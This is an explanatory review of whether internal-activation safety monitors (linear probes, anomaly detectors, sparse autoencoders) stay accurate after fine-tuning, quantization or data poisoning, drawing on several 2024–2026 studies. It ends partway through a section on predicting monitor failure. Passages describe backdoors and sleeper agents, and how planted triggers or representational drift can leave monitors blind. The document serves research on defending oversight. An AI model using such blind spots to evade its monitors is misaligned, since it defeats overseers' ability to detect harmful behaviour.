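# Robustness of internal-representation monitors to fine-tuning and training-data poisoning

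## What an internal monitor reads and what it assumes

A large language model turns text into numbers, passes the numbers through a stack of layers, and turns the result back into text. An internal monitor is a detector that takes the intermediate numbers, called activations, as its input, whereas most other safety filters work on text alone. The monitor raises a flag when the activations match a pattern its builders associate with trouble, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, a deceptive answer, or a behaviour that someone planted in the model during training.

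A monitor's builders fit it to one version of a model. Developers may later train the model further, compress it or replace it with a successor, and any of these steps can change the activations that the same text produces. An attacker who slips examples into the model's training data can also teach the model something that its developers do not know about and so cannot include in the monitor's training examples. In either case, the monitor may miss the problem.

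### Activations and directions

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token a transformer, the standard design for such models, starts with a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and sends it through the layers in turn. Each layer computes a further vector, drawing on earlier tokens as well, and adds it to what was there before:

new vector = old vector + the layer's output

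Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into probabilities for the next token. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position for a given input. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, each activation has 4,096 numbers. The model has 32 layers, so it computes 3,200 activations for a 100-token prompt before generating any output.

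A single one of the 4,096 numbers seldom means anything by itself, so researchers look for directions, which are vectors in activation space along which a property varies. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) derived a "safety direction" from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words, such as "kill" in killing a Python process and killing a person. He subtracted the average activation of the safe prompts from that of the unsafe prompts.

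### How a probe learns and scores

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that detects one property. Its builder collects prompts, labels each as having the property or not, runs them through the model, records the activations at a chosen layer and fits the classifier to them. A few hundred labelled examples can be enough. A linear probe consists of a weight vector w and an offset b, and its score for an activation x is

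score = w·x + b

where w·x means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products.

Suppose activations had two numbers instead of 4,096, and that they average (1, 2) for harmless prompts and (4, 6) for harmful ones. A difference-of-means probe uses the difference between these averages as its weights, so w = (3, 4). Setting b = −23.5 makes the score zero halfway between the two averages. A new prompt with activation (3, 5) scores 3×3 + 4×5 − 23.5 = 5.5, on the harmful side. The average harmless prompt scores −12.5.

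Logistic regression, the other common method, converts each score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of 2 becomes 0.88. It adjusts w and b step by step until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. Unlike the difference of means, it takes into account how widely each group scatters, and the examples near the boundary influence it most.

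In both kinds of probe, the score depends only on movement along w. Shifting the activation (3, 5) by (−4, 3), which is perpendicular to w, moves it to (−1, 8) but leaves the score at 5.5. When a model changes, its activations can therefore move a long way without affecting a probe's score, while a smaller shift along w can make the score unreliable.

A prompt yields one activation per token, and the builder must choose which to use. Tsatsos averaged the last eight. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) used only the final one. Averaging over all tokens is risky in long prompts because the harmless tokens can outweigh the harmful ones. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found that their linear probe with whole-prompt averaging missed 14% of short cyberattack requests and 99% of those buried in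 very long prompts.

### Monitors that need no examples of the bad behaviour

Training a probe requires labelled examples of whatever it should catch, whereas an anomaly detector needs only normal examples. The detector's builder runs the model on a trusted set of inputs, on which the model is known to behave normally, and records the activations. The detector then scores each new input by how far its activations fall from the recorded ones. A common measure divides the distance in each direction by the normal spread in that direction, so a deviation counts for more where normal activations vary little.

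This makes anomaly detectors the natural choice against a planted behaviour that nobody has observed yet. However, they are less precise than a probe for harmful requests, which at least measures something related to harm. An unusual activation may come from an attack, but it may also come from harmless text, such as a poem in a rare language.

A third way to read activations is to use a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks each activation into a sum of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts on which it is active, and can then watch the features they care about. This monitor depends on the dictionary still fitting the model, so it too can go out of date.

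### Thresholds, false alarms and AUC

To turn scores into decisions, someone must pick a threshold, and the monitor flags any input that scores above it. Recall is the share of harmful inputs that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. For example, suppose three harmful prompts score 9, 4 and 1, and three harmless ones score 2, −3 and −5. At a threshold of 0, the monitor flags all three harmful prompts and one of the three harmless ones. Raising the threshold to 3 removes the false positive, but the monitor then misses the harmful prompt that scored 1.

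AUC summarises the ranking without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The example has nine positive-negative pairs, and the harmful prompt scores higher in eight of them, so the AUC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

A monitor can have a good AUC and still be useless, because harmful requests are rare. If 100 out of a million requests are harmful, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 90 of them and raises about 10,000 false alarms. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that developers therefore care most about performance at very low false-positive rates, where ordinary AUC is an unreliable guide. Duan reports recall at false-positive rates of 1% and 5% alongside AUC.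 Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when they chose thresholds for their probes.

Thresholds also transfer less well to new data than rankings do. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, then applied it to toxic prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, where it caught between 19% and 34%, depending on the model. The models had not been updated between the two tests and only the prompts differed, so when a monitor fails after an update, the cause may be a change in the prompts rather than the update.

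### Why developers use probes

The main reason to use an internal monitor is that it needs little extra computation. The model must compute its activations anyway to answer, so the only added work is the probe's own arithmetic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small separate model, Gemma 3 4B, as the filter takes about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

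That makes it practical to screen everything. These Anthropic researchers built a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the same two-stage arrangement for cybersecurity requests. At Google DeepMind, work by Kramár and colleagues informed the probes now used in user-facing versions of Gemini.

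The other attraction is access to states that the text does not show. The evidence is decent but mixed. In the Anthropic tests on jailbreak attempts, a probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and combining a probe with a text classifier worked better than using either alone. This suggests that the probe picks up information the text classifier misses. Tsatsos compared his probes with a simple classifier that used only the characters of the prompt. On XSTest the probes did clearly better, with AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93 against 0.73. On OR-Bench the margin shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sound dangerous, so a "harmfulness" probe is partly detecting alarming language.

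### How models change, and how an attacker can change them

Developers update models in several ways, and the differences matter for a monitor:

- Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on chosen pairs of inputs and outputs, adjusting the weights (the model's learned numbers) so that the desired outputs become more probable.
- Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. It replaces a weight matrix W by W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank of 16 that Duan used, the addition has under 1% as many numbers as W. Developers can keep the adapter separate or merge it into the weights.
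- Reinforcement learning lets the model produce its own outputs, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more probable.
- Distillation trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the distilled models in Tsatsos's study by fine-tuning existing open models on 800,000 samples curated with its reasoning model R1.
- Quantization involves no new training. It stores each weight in fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16, which saves memory and introduces rounding errors. QLoRA combines the two techniques by training an adapter on top of a quantized model.

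Drift is any change that such an update makes to the activations a given input produces. All of these methods can cause it, even when no one intends harm.

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples to plant a behaviour in the model. The attacker doesn't need to change the weights directly, because the developer's own training run instils the behaviour. Some planted behaviours appear on many kinds of input, but a backdoor appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, so ordinary testing is likely to miss it. Researchers have deliberately built models with backdoors to study them. Tsatsos describes the "sleeper agents" examined at Anthropic in 2024, which behave normally until a trigger appears and harmfully afterwards.

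### Two assumptions

Anyone who uses a frozen probe, one fitted before a model was updated and left unchanged, on the updated model relies on what Tsatsos calls the preserved-representation assumption and Duan calls an "implicit contract". The assumption holds for a given property, probe and update if the updated model represents the property closely enough to the original that the frozen probe still separates inputs with the property from inputs without it. The usual test compares the frozen probe's AUC on the same inputs before and after the update. The AUC stayed nearly constant in Tsatsos's experiments and often fell after fine-tuning in Duan's.

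The assumption can hold even if an update shifts the activations, but the old threshold may no longer work. If an update adds (2, 0) to every activation in the two-number example, every score rises by 6. The ranking doesn't change, so the AUC doesn't either, but harmless prompts that used to score −4 now score 2 and set off the alarm.

Using an anomaly detector to look for backdoors relies on the separability assumption that inputs which trigger a planted behaviour produce activations the detector can distinguish from those of normal inputs. The detector must score triggering inputs above nearly all normal ones, using only the layers and token positions it reads and a trusted set for reference.

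Either assumption can fail while the other holds. Suppose fine-tuning rotates the harmfulness direction by 90 degrees around the midpoint of the two groups. Harmful prompts now average (0.5, 5.5) and harmless ones (4.5, 2.5). The frozen probe, with w = (3, 4) and b = −23.5, scores both averages at exactly 0, so it no longer separates the groups. If the same model also has a backdoor whose trigger sends activations to (20, 20), an anomaly detector fitted to the updated model's normal activations will easily flag the triggered activations.

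Now suppose the update leaves both groups at (1, 2) and (4, 6), so the frozen probe works as well as before, but the poisoned data has planted a backdoor. Inputs with the trigger produce activations close to (1, 2), in the middle of the harmless group, so the anomaly detector gives them an ordinary score. The model behaves differently on these inputs, so its computation must differ somewhere, but the difference may lie at another layer or token position, or be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. Refitting the harmfulness probe would not help, because it is still accurate about the property it was trained to detect.

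## How fine-tuning changes a model's internal representations

The usual fine-tuning objectives score only a model's outputs. They do not penalize changes to the activations, so the activations can change in any way that does not make the outputs worse.

A linear network's hidden activations can change while its output stays the same. Suppose the network computes a hidden activation h = Ax from its input x, and an output y = Bh, where A and B are matrices. If R is a matrix that rotates space by 40 degrees, replacing A with RA and B with BR⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because BR⁻¹RAx = BAx. But every hidden activation has turned by 40 degrees, so a probe that reads h now receives different values. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses networks of this kind and includes a simulated random walk through weight settings that all compute the same function. A linear decoder fitted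 at the start of the walk quickly loses accuracy.

Fine-tuning a language model is much more constrained than a random walk, since it starts from trained weights and usually changes them modestly. All the layers of a transformer also share one residual stream, so rotating the activations at one layer would require matching changes in every later layer. These constraints probably help probes keep working after fine-tuning, but they don't guarantee it. Even if a model passes all its behavioural tests, its representations may have changed enough to make the monitor inaccurate.

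### Four kinds of change

The two-number example from the previous section is enough to distinguish the main kinds of change. In that example, harmless prompts average (1, 2), harmful ones average (4, 6), and the frozen probe has w = (3, 4) and b = −23.5.

In a shift, the update adds the same vector to every activation, like the (2, 0) that raised every score by 6 in the previous section, so the difference between the groups is still (3, 4).

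In a rotation, the line from the harmless average to the harmful average turns. If it turns by 60 degrees around its midpoint, the difference between the averages becomes roughly (−2.0, 4.6), and the harmful average scores 12.5 points above the harmless one instead of 25.

In feature drift, the directions stay the same but different inputs activate them. Suppose the second number measures how violent a prompt sounds, and fine-tuning makes it rise for prompts about surgery as well. Harmless questions about surgery then move from (1, 2) to (1, 7) and score 7.5, which puts them on the harmful side, while all other prompts keep their old scores.

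Erasure removes the difference between the groups. If the activations for harmful and harmless prompts both average (2.5, 4) and are distributed the same way around that average, no probe can separate them, however it is trained.

| Change | Frozen probe's ranking | Old threshold | Newly trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | Unchanged | Wrong, unless the shift is perpendicular to w | Works |
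| Rotation | Worse as the angle grows | Unreliable | Works |
| Feature drift | Worse on some inputs, possibly better on others | Unreliable | Usually works |
| Erasure | No better than chance | Useless | No better than chance |

A real update usually mixes several of these.

### Shifts

A shift in a probe's scores that preserves their ranking does not change the AUC, so a developer who checks only AUC will not notice it. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of benign prompts, then kept the probes and thresholds fixed across 16 public model updates. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC changed by at most 0.006 in their 18 main comparisons. For a service with 100,000 harmless prompts a day, the worst case would mean about 15,000 false alarms a day instead of 1,000.

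If benign scores follow a bell curve, a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate lies 2.3 standard deviations above their average, and one with a 15% rate lies 1.0 above it. An upward shift of 1.3 standard deviations in the scores would therefore be enough to raise the false-positive rate from 1% to 15%. For actual updates, Shire and Kim found that they had to include the change in the scores' spread as well as the change in their average. With both, they could account for the new false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in about 90% of 63 cases.

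The average change in activations can also carry information about the training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studies models fine-tuned for one narrow purpose. The researchers averaged the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations, translated that average into tokens, and had a grader model pick out the tokens relevant to the fine-tuning objective. This average difference affects a frozen probe only to the extent that it points along w.

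### How much a rotation costs

The damage from a rotation is easy to calculate if the activations have a simple shape. Let the harmless and harmful groups each form a round cloud, meaning a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. Let D be the distance between their centres. A probe whose weights point from one centre to the other produces two bell curves of scores, and their separation in standard deviations is

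d' = D/σ

AUC compares the scores of a random harmful and a random harmless prompt. Measured along the line between the centres, the difference between two such scores is itself Gaussian. Its mean is D and its standard deviation is √2·σ, because the variances add. Hence

AUC = Φ(d'/√2), or d' = √2·Φ⁻¹(AUC)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it.

Now let fine-tuning turn the line between the centres by an angle θ without changing D or σ. The frozen probe still measures along the old line, on which the centres are only D·cos θ apart. The clouds are round, so their width along that line is the same as before. The probe keeps a share cos θ of the separation:

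new AUC = Φ(cos θ · Φ⁻¹(old AUC))

For a probe with an AUC of 0.90, Φ⁻¹(AUC) is 1.28. A rotation of 30 degrees reduces this value to 1.11, which lowers the AUC to 0.87. A rotation of 60 degrees reduces it to 0.64, which lowers the AUC to 0.74. At 90 degrees the probe does no better than chance, and beyond that it tends to rank harmful prompts below harmless ones.

| Rotation | AUC, starting from 0.90 | AUC, starting from 0.99 | Recall at 1% false positives, starting from AUC 0.99 |
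|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.90 | 0.99 | 83% |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.98 | 70% |
| 45° | 0.82 | 0.95 | 50% |
| 60° | 0.74 | 0.88 | 25% |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1% |

The cosine falls slowly at first, so moderate rotations lower AUC only slightly. For the 17 to 35 degrees that Tsatsos measured, an AUC of 0.90 would drop to between 0.89 and 0.85, and his probes lost less than that. Recall at a strict threshold is more sensitive. Even with the threshold reset to keep false positives at 1%, as in the last column, a 30-degree rotation lowers recall by 13 percentage points and AUC by only one.

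Real activations do not form round clouds. The general expression for the separation is

d' = w·Δ / √(wᵀΣw)

where Δ is the difference between the two centres and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how widely the activations scatter in each direction. Logistic regression tends to favour directions in which the groups scatter little. If the whole cloud turns and a wide part of it comes into line with w, the denominator grows and the probe loses more than the cosine rule predicts. It loses less if the scatter along w shrinks.

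### Why perpendicular movement is free

A probe's score does not change when activations move perpendicular to w, and some rotations move them only in this way. For example, if the activations are three-dimensional and w points straight up, rotating them all about the vertical axis moves nearly every point without changing its height, so no score changes.

The angle between the old and new directions is not enough to determine whether a monitor has deteriorated, because fine-tuning can add a difference between the two groups that the old probe does not measure. In the two-number example, suppose the difference between the averages changes from (3, 4) to (−1, 7) by adding (−4, 3), which is perpendicular to w. The direction turns by 45 degrees, but w·Δ is still 25, so the frozen probe works exactly as well as before if the scatter along w is unchanged. The cosine rule still holds, but it gives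 the old probe's separation as a share of the updated model's own separation, which has grown from 5 to 7.07. A new probe would do better than the old one.

A space of 4,096 dimensions has 4,095 independent directions perpendicular to w, so representations can shift in many ways without changing the probe's score. A displacement in a random direction typically has only about 1/64 of its length along w. But fine-tuning does not shift representations at random, and training that changes how a model treats dangerous requests is more likely than other training to affect the directions that a harmfulness probe uses.

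### Truthfulness keeps its direction and refusal does not

The clearest evidence that properties differ in this respect comes from *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares base models, trained only to predict text, with versions that developers post-trained into assistants. The main example is Llama-3.1-8B and its "Instruct" version.

Researchers first looked for where the base and post-trained (Instruct) models store facts. They ran a model on a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", replaced one activation with the corresponding one from a true statement about Paris, and measured how far the model's answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE. They repeated this for every layer and token position to map where the relevant knowledge is stored. The maps for the base and Instruct models correlated at 0.98 or more on all seven datasets.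 Inserting activations from the base model into the post-trained model nearly always had the intended effect. Inserting them the other way often failed, which suggests that post-training kept the old representations and added new ones.

To study truthfulness, Du and colleagues built difference-of-means probes from true and false statements about subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols. They trained on five datasets and tested on a sixth, rotating through all six. On the Instruct model's activations, probes trained on the base model were 80.9% to 98.9% accurate, and probes trained on the Instruct model itself were 82.5% to 98.8% accurate. Depending on the dataset, the base-model probe was between 2.3 points worse and 3.8 points better than the Instruct-model probe. Results for Mistral-7B were similar.

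On four of the six datasets, the base probe was more accurate on the Instruct model than on the base model. Its accuracy on statements about cities rose from 81% to 96%. Either post-training moved true and false statements further apart along the probe's direction, or the probe's boundary happened to fall in a better place. However, the datasets consist of short factual statements, and a direction that separates true ones from false ones may not detect a model that is lying to a user.

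The result for refusal was different. Du and colleagues computed a "refusal direction" by subtracting the average activation for 128 harmless prompts from the average for 128 harmful ones. They added this direction to a model's activations while it processed harmless requests. The table shows how many of 100 harmless prompts each model then refused.

| Model | Nothing added | Base model's direction added | Own direction added |
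|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 1% | 59% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning only | 1% | 85% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B chat | 3% | 27% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B instruction-tuned | 2% | 9% | 75% |

The model with only supervised fine-tuning is an exception, because the base direction works better in it than in the base model. Du and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning left this model unusually ready to refuse, and that the later preference training in Instruct reduced the tendency. The comparison cannot settle this, because the model is a separate fine-tune of the same base on a public dataset called Tülu 3, not an earlier stage of Meta's Instruct. The two models therefore differ in training data as well as training stage. The Tülu model's direction induced refusal in Instruct almost as well as Instruct's own, producing refusals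 on 98% of harmless prompts, although the two directions were not interchangeable in every test.

The low similarity between the base and Instruct directions may also be partly due to how they were measured. The researchers chose the token position that worked best for each model, the fourth from last in the base model and the last in Instruct, and the two models used different prompt formats.

A harmfulness probe from the base model may still work on Instruct, even though its builder would use the same contrast between harmful and harmless prompts. The probe only needs the two groups to remain separated along its direction, while inducing refusal also requires the later layers to respond to that direction by refusing. A base model can represent that a request is harmful but have only a weak link between that representation and refusal. Among the monitors that Duan tested, the one for refusal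 was the most stable, although the updates in those tests started from models that had already learned to refuse.

### Old features on new inputs

Sparse autoencoders show the same changes in more detail than a single direction can. Developers would also like to reuse them, since training them takes a lot of compute.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) reported encouraging early results in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, where they applied autoencoders trained on base models to the corresponding chat models. In Mistral-7B, they replaced a middle layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much the model's next-token prediction suffered. The base autoencoder preserved 98.85% of the performance, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model. The gap was wider in the activations themselves, where the base autoencoder explained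 61% of the variance and the chat one 69%, so a small loss in prediction can coincide with a larger loss of detail.

Transfer failed on Gemma v1 2B, whose base and chat weights differ by an unusually large amount. It also failed on some very large activations, under 1% of the total, that occur mostly at the start-of-text marker and at line breaks. For Mistral, Kissane and colleagues fixed this second problem by training the old autoencoder on 5 million more tokens, whereas training a new one took 800 million. They attributed the successful transfers to the similarity of the base and chat activations.

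In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue that similarity is only part of the explanation. They trained autoencoders with 65,536 features on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, at three depths each. Reconstruction became 7% to 8% worse when they moved from base models processing ordinary web text to chat models processing conversations. Changing the text while keeping the base model accounted for about 5%, and changing the model added 2% to 3%. Reconstruction hardly worsened for Qwen, perhaps because its base models had already been trained on many conversations.

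Galichin and colleagues then ran base and chat models on identical text and selected the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 (1 means the vectors point in the same direction). These made up 13% of tokens in early and late layers and 17% in middle ones. At these tokens, the autoencoder's reconstruction of the chat activation had 30% to 70% of the squared error produced by substituting the base activation. The sets of active features had an overlap score of 0.1 to 0.5, where 1 means identical sets. With 100 features active at a time, that is between 18 and 67 in common. The old autoencoder could still describe the new activations, but with a different set of features, which they call feature drift.

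The overlap figures apply to tokens selected for their divergence, so they overstate the change at a typical token. The experiment also can't identify new features, because a base autoencoder can describe an activation only as a mixture of base features and leaves anything new in the unexplained remainder.

Researchers can use crosscoders to look for new features directly. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models and gives each feature a direction in each model, so a feature with almost no presence in the base model is a candidate for something that fine-tuning introduced. Galichin and colleagues cite earlier crosscoder work that found such features for tool use and apologies. Because crosscoders are trained to use few features, they can make a shared concept look specific to one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al.,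 2025) presents a version meant to remove this artifact.

A case study of refusal in Gemma-2-2B suggests that both accounts are partly right. Galichin and colleagues approximated the chat model's refusal direction by combining the 64 base-dictionary features that responded most strongly to harmful prompts in that model. The combined direction had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the real one, and adding it to the activations for harmless prompts caused refusals about half the time. Only five of these features were also among the 64 that responded most strongly to harmful prompts in the base model, and the direction built from the base model's 64 almost never caused a refusal. So fine-tuning had repurposed existing features. But a cosine similarity of 0.51 leaves about three-quarters of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained, and new features may account for some of it.

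Fine-tuning can make a feature's label outdated, which is a practical danger for a monitor that watches individual features. A feature named for the texts that activated it in the base model may activate on quite different texts in the chat model.

### When raw activations hardly seem to move

Most of these comparisons involve large updates, often with several training stages on mixed data. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) studied single tasks by fine-tuning four copies of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, one each on logical inference, school mathematics, refusal of harmful requests and tool calling. The tool-calling copy was trained on only 50 examples, and the others on 2,000 each.

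Fine-tuning changed the raw activations only slightly. Their cosine similarity before and after training was at least 0.96 for every task at all three layers that Chopra examined. The features that an autoencoder from the original model extracted from these activations changed much more. At layer 22 of 26, the similarity of the feature values fell to 0.56 for logical inference and 0.71 for mathematics and for refusal. Even training on the 50 tool-calling examples reduced it to 0.87.

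Part of the explanation is that a cosine similarity of 0.96 still allows a substantial change. It corresponds to an angle of 16 degrees, so the part of the new activation perpendicular to the old one is 28% as long as the new activation. Raw cosine similarity can also miss important changes when all activations share a large component. If harmless prompts average (100, 2) and harmful ones (100, 6), the cosine similarity between the two averages is 0.999. Fine-tuning could erase the entire difference between the groups, and the raw activations would still look almost identical to the originals.

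The feature values, by contrast, can exaggerate a change. The autoencoders in this study set a feature to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, so a slight movement across the threshold switches the feature on or off. The same movement may barely change the output of a probe that reads one direction. Neither measure can replace testing the monitor itself.

The changes were also concentrated in fewer directions in early layers than in late ones. After subtracting the average shift, Chopra found that a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the remaining variation at layer 7, but the leading direction accounted for only 17% to 33% at layer 22. Most of this variation would therefore have little effect on a layer 7 probe whose weights are nearly perpendicular to that direction. The variation is harder to avoid at layer 22 because it spreads over many directions.

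Chopra also concludes that safety training acts unusually early in the network, but the evidence is weak. The conclusion is based on finding 30 altered features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. The method collected ten features for each direction it classed as an outlier, so these counts mostly reflect three outlier directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. On the refusal task, changes were larger at layer 22 by both similarity measures, which is evidence against the conclusion. The study covers one small model.

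### Telling erasure from rotation

When a frozen probe's accuracy drops to chance, the model may represent the property along a different direction or may no longer represent it. Researchers can check by training a new probe on the updated model with labeled data. If the new probe succeeds, the model still represents the property. Failure is harder to interpret, because the new probe may have had too few training examples or read the wrong layer, or the model may now represent the property in a way that no linear probe can read.

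The evidence so far suggests that erasure is uncommon after ordinary fine-tuning. Duan found that retrained probes recovered most of the lost performance. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) reports an extreme case of rotation in Qwen3-0.6B after reinforcement learning. The direction that distinguishes reasoning problems from factual questions had an average cosine similarity of 0.45 with the original direction, an angle of about 63 degrees. New probes still separated the two kinds of question perfectly, but the result comes from one small model, and a simple word-frequency classifier did almost as well.

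Under the cosine rule, a frozen probe in Nabi's model would keep less than half of the updated model's separation. That might still be enough to rank these prompts well, because the two groups hardly overlapped to begin with. The same loss would harm the ranking more for a property that starts with an AUC of 0.90, because its groups already overlap.

Training can erase readable content from a model's activations when the objective acts on them directly. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes an objective that removed this content at every strength the researchers tried, whereas in continued training the content drifted but remained recoverable. The erasure did not make the model worse at predicting text, so a standard language-modelling test would not have detected it.

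## Whether a monitor fitted before fine-tuning works afterwards

The two studies that directly test the assumption that fine-tuning preserves representations seem to disagree. Fine-tuning often damaged Duan's frozen probes but hardly affected Tsatsos's. Comparing results on the same prompts removes much, but not all, of the disagreement.

### Fine-tuning damages probes far more often than quantization

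Duan started from two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and built four monitors:

- The harmfulness monitor learned from WildGuardMix, a dataset of prompts with labels for harm.
- The privacy monitor detected personal details in otherwise similar text.
- The refusal-compliance monitor used XSTest. Despite its name, it separated prompts that a model should answer from prompts it should refuse, and did not predict what the model would do.
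- The high-stakes monitor used synthetic templates, so Duan treats its results as diagnostic only.

Each probe reads the final token of the prompt at one of six layers. For each layer, Duan trained five copies of the probe on different samples of the training data.

Duan tested twelve updates: five forms of quantization, three LoRA adapters (trained for general instruction following, for safety and for removing private information), the same three adapters merged into the weights, and a safety adapter trained with QLoRA. Duan completed 2,520 of 2,880 planned "cells", each a combination of model, monitor, update, layer and training sample. The rest were missing because three of the quantization methods had no public Gemma version.

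Before the full run, Duan set two criteria for damage. A big drop is a fall in AUC of 0.05 or more, and an operational failure is an AUC below 0.70 after the update. Duan counted only probes that started with an AUC of 0.75 or above, and every probe met that threshold.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit or 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
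| Weight-only quantization (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Of the 840 quantization cells, 1.9% had a big drop. With any cut-off from 0.03 to 0.07 for what counts as a big drop, the rate stays below 7% for quantization and above 35% for every kind of fine-tuning. Merging an adapter into the weights made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the training, not from how the developer serves the adapter.

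The percentages are less precise than you would expect from the number of cells. Merging involves no new training, so all 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from eight training runs, four for each model. Duan's confidence intervals (40% to 47% for LoRA) treat the cells as independent, so they are too narrow. When Duan trained the safety adapter three times with different random seeds, the median change in AUC varied by up to 0.024, which is sizeable compared with a typical loss of 0.037. The gap between fine-tuning and quantization is wide enough to remain despite this uncertainty, but other adapters could easily give 30% or 60% instead of 43%.

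### Some monitors are more fragile than others

The four monitors went through the same updates with very different results.

| Monitor | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Median change in recall at 1% false positives | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | −7 points | 57% | 28% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10 points | 36% | 4% |
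| High-stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −12 points | 21% | 4% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3 points | 8% | 0% |

These figures include quantization, which makes up a third of each monitor's cells and caused only 16 of the 768 big drops. Among the fine-tuning cells alone, privacy probes had a big drop in 82% to 86% and refusal-compliance probes in 8% to 12%.

Monitors that start with a low AUC also reach a fixed cut-off of 0.05 more easily. If the scores are normally distributed, AUC can be converted into a separation between harmful and harmless prompts, as in the cosine rule. A 0.05 fall in AUC then means a loss of about 35% of the separation for a refusal-compliance probe, but only 19% for a privacy probe. Converted in the same way, the median changes in the table are losses of roughly 8% for refusal-compliance, 12% for harmfulness and for high-stakes, and 31% for privacy. The privacy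 monitor is still fragile by this measure, but the other three are closer to one another than their big-drop rates suggest.

Duan attributes the gap between quantization and fine-tuning to the fact that quantization methods are designed to keep the model's outputs the same, while fine-tuning is not. In practice, preserving the outputs seems to keep the activations nearly the same too. Newly trained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC in the 42 cells where Duan tried them, so the property usually survives fine-tuning. The change to the activations is more complex than a rotation. In the continued-training experiments of *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, undoing a pure rotation recovered only about half of what the probe had lost. Recovering the rest required stretching or skewing the activations along some 16 to 64 directions.

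Duan offers two explanations for the privacy monitor's decline. The first is that personal details are a narrow feature, which the model may represent along directions where activations vary little and which fine-tuning can easily displace. The second is that some of the adapters trained the model to handle personal information differently. The second explanation cannot be enough on its own, because in a smaller set of tests the privacy monitor lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC under every update, including safety training. Training on a topic also does not always damage the monitor for that topic, since safety training left the refusal-compliance monitor fairly stable. Duan did not examine which directions moved, so both explanations are guesses.

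Monitors applied to the model's response may degrade more after fine-tuning than those applied to the prompt. In 12 cells where Duan compared the two, response probes lost 0.082 AUC, compared with 0.030 for prompt probes.

### Predicting which monitors will fail

Retesting every monitor after every update takes labelled data and computing time, so Duan tried to predict the damage in advance using standard machine-learning models such as random forests. These predictors used only information available before anyone tests the updated model: the type of update, the monitor, the layer, the probe's accuracy on the original model, and geometric measures such as the distance between the centres of the two classes.

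Duan compared the predictors with lookup tables of average losses, such as the average for a given update at a given layer, because simple regularities could account for much of any success. Duan measured success by Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of the losses matches the real order and 0 if the two are unrelated. Each test held out part of the data entirely.

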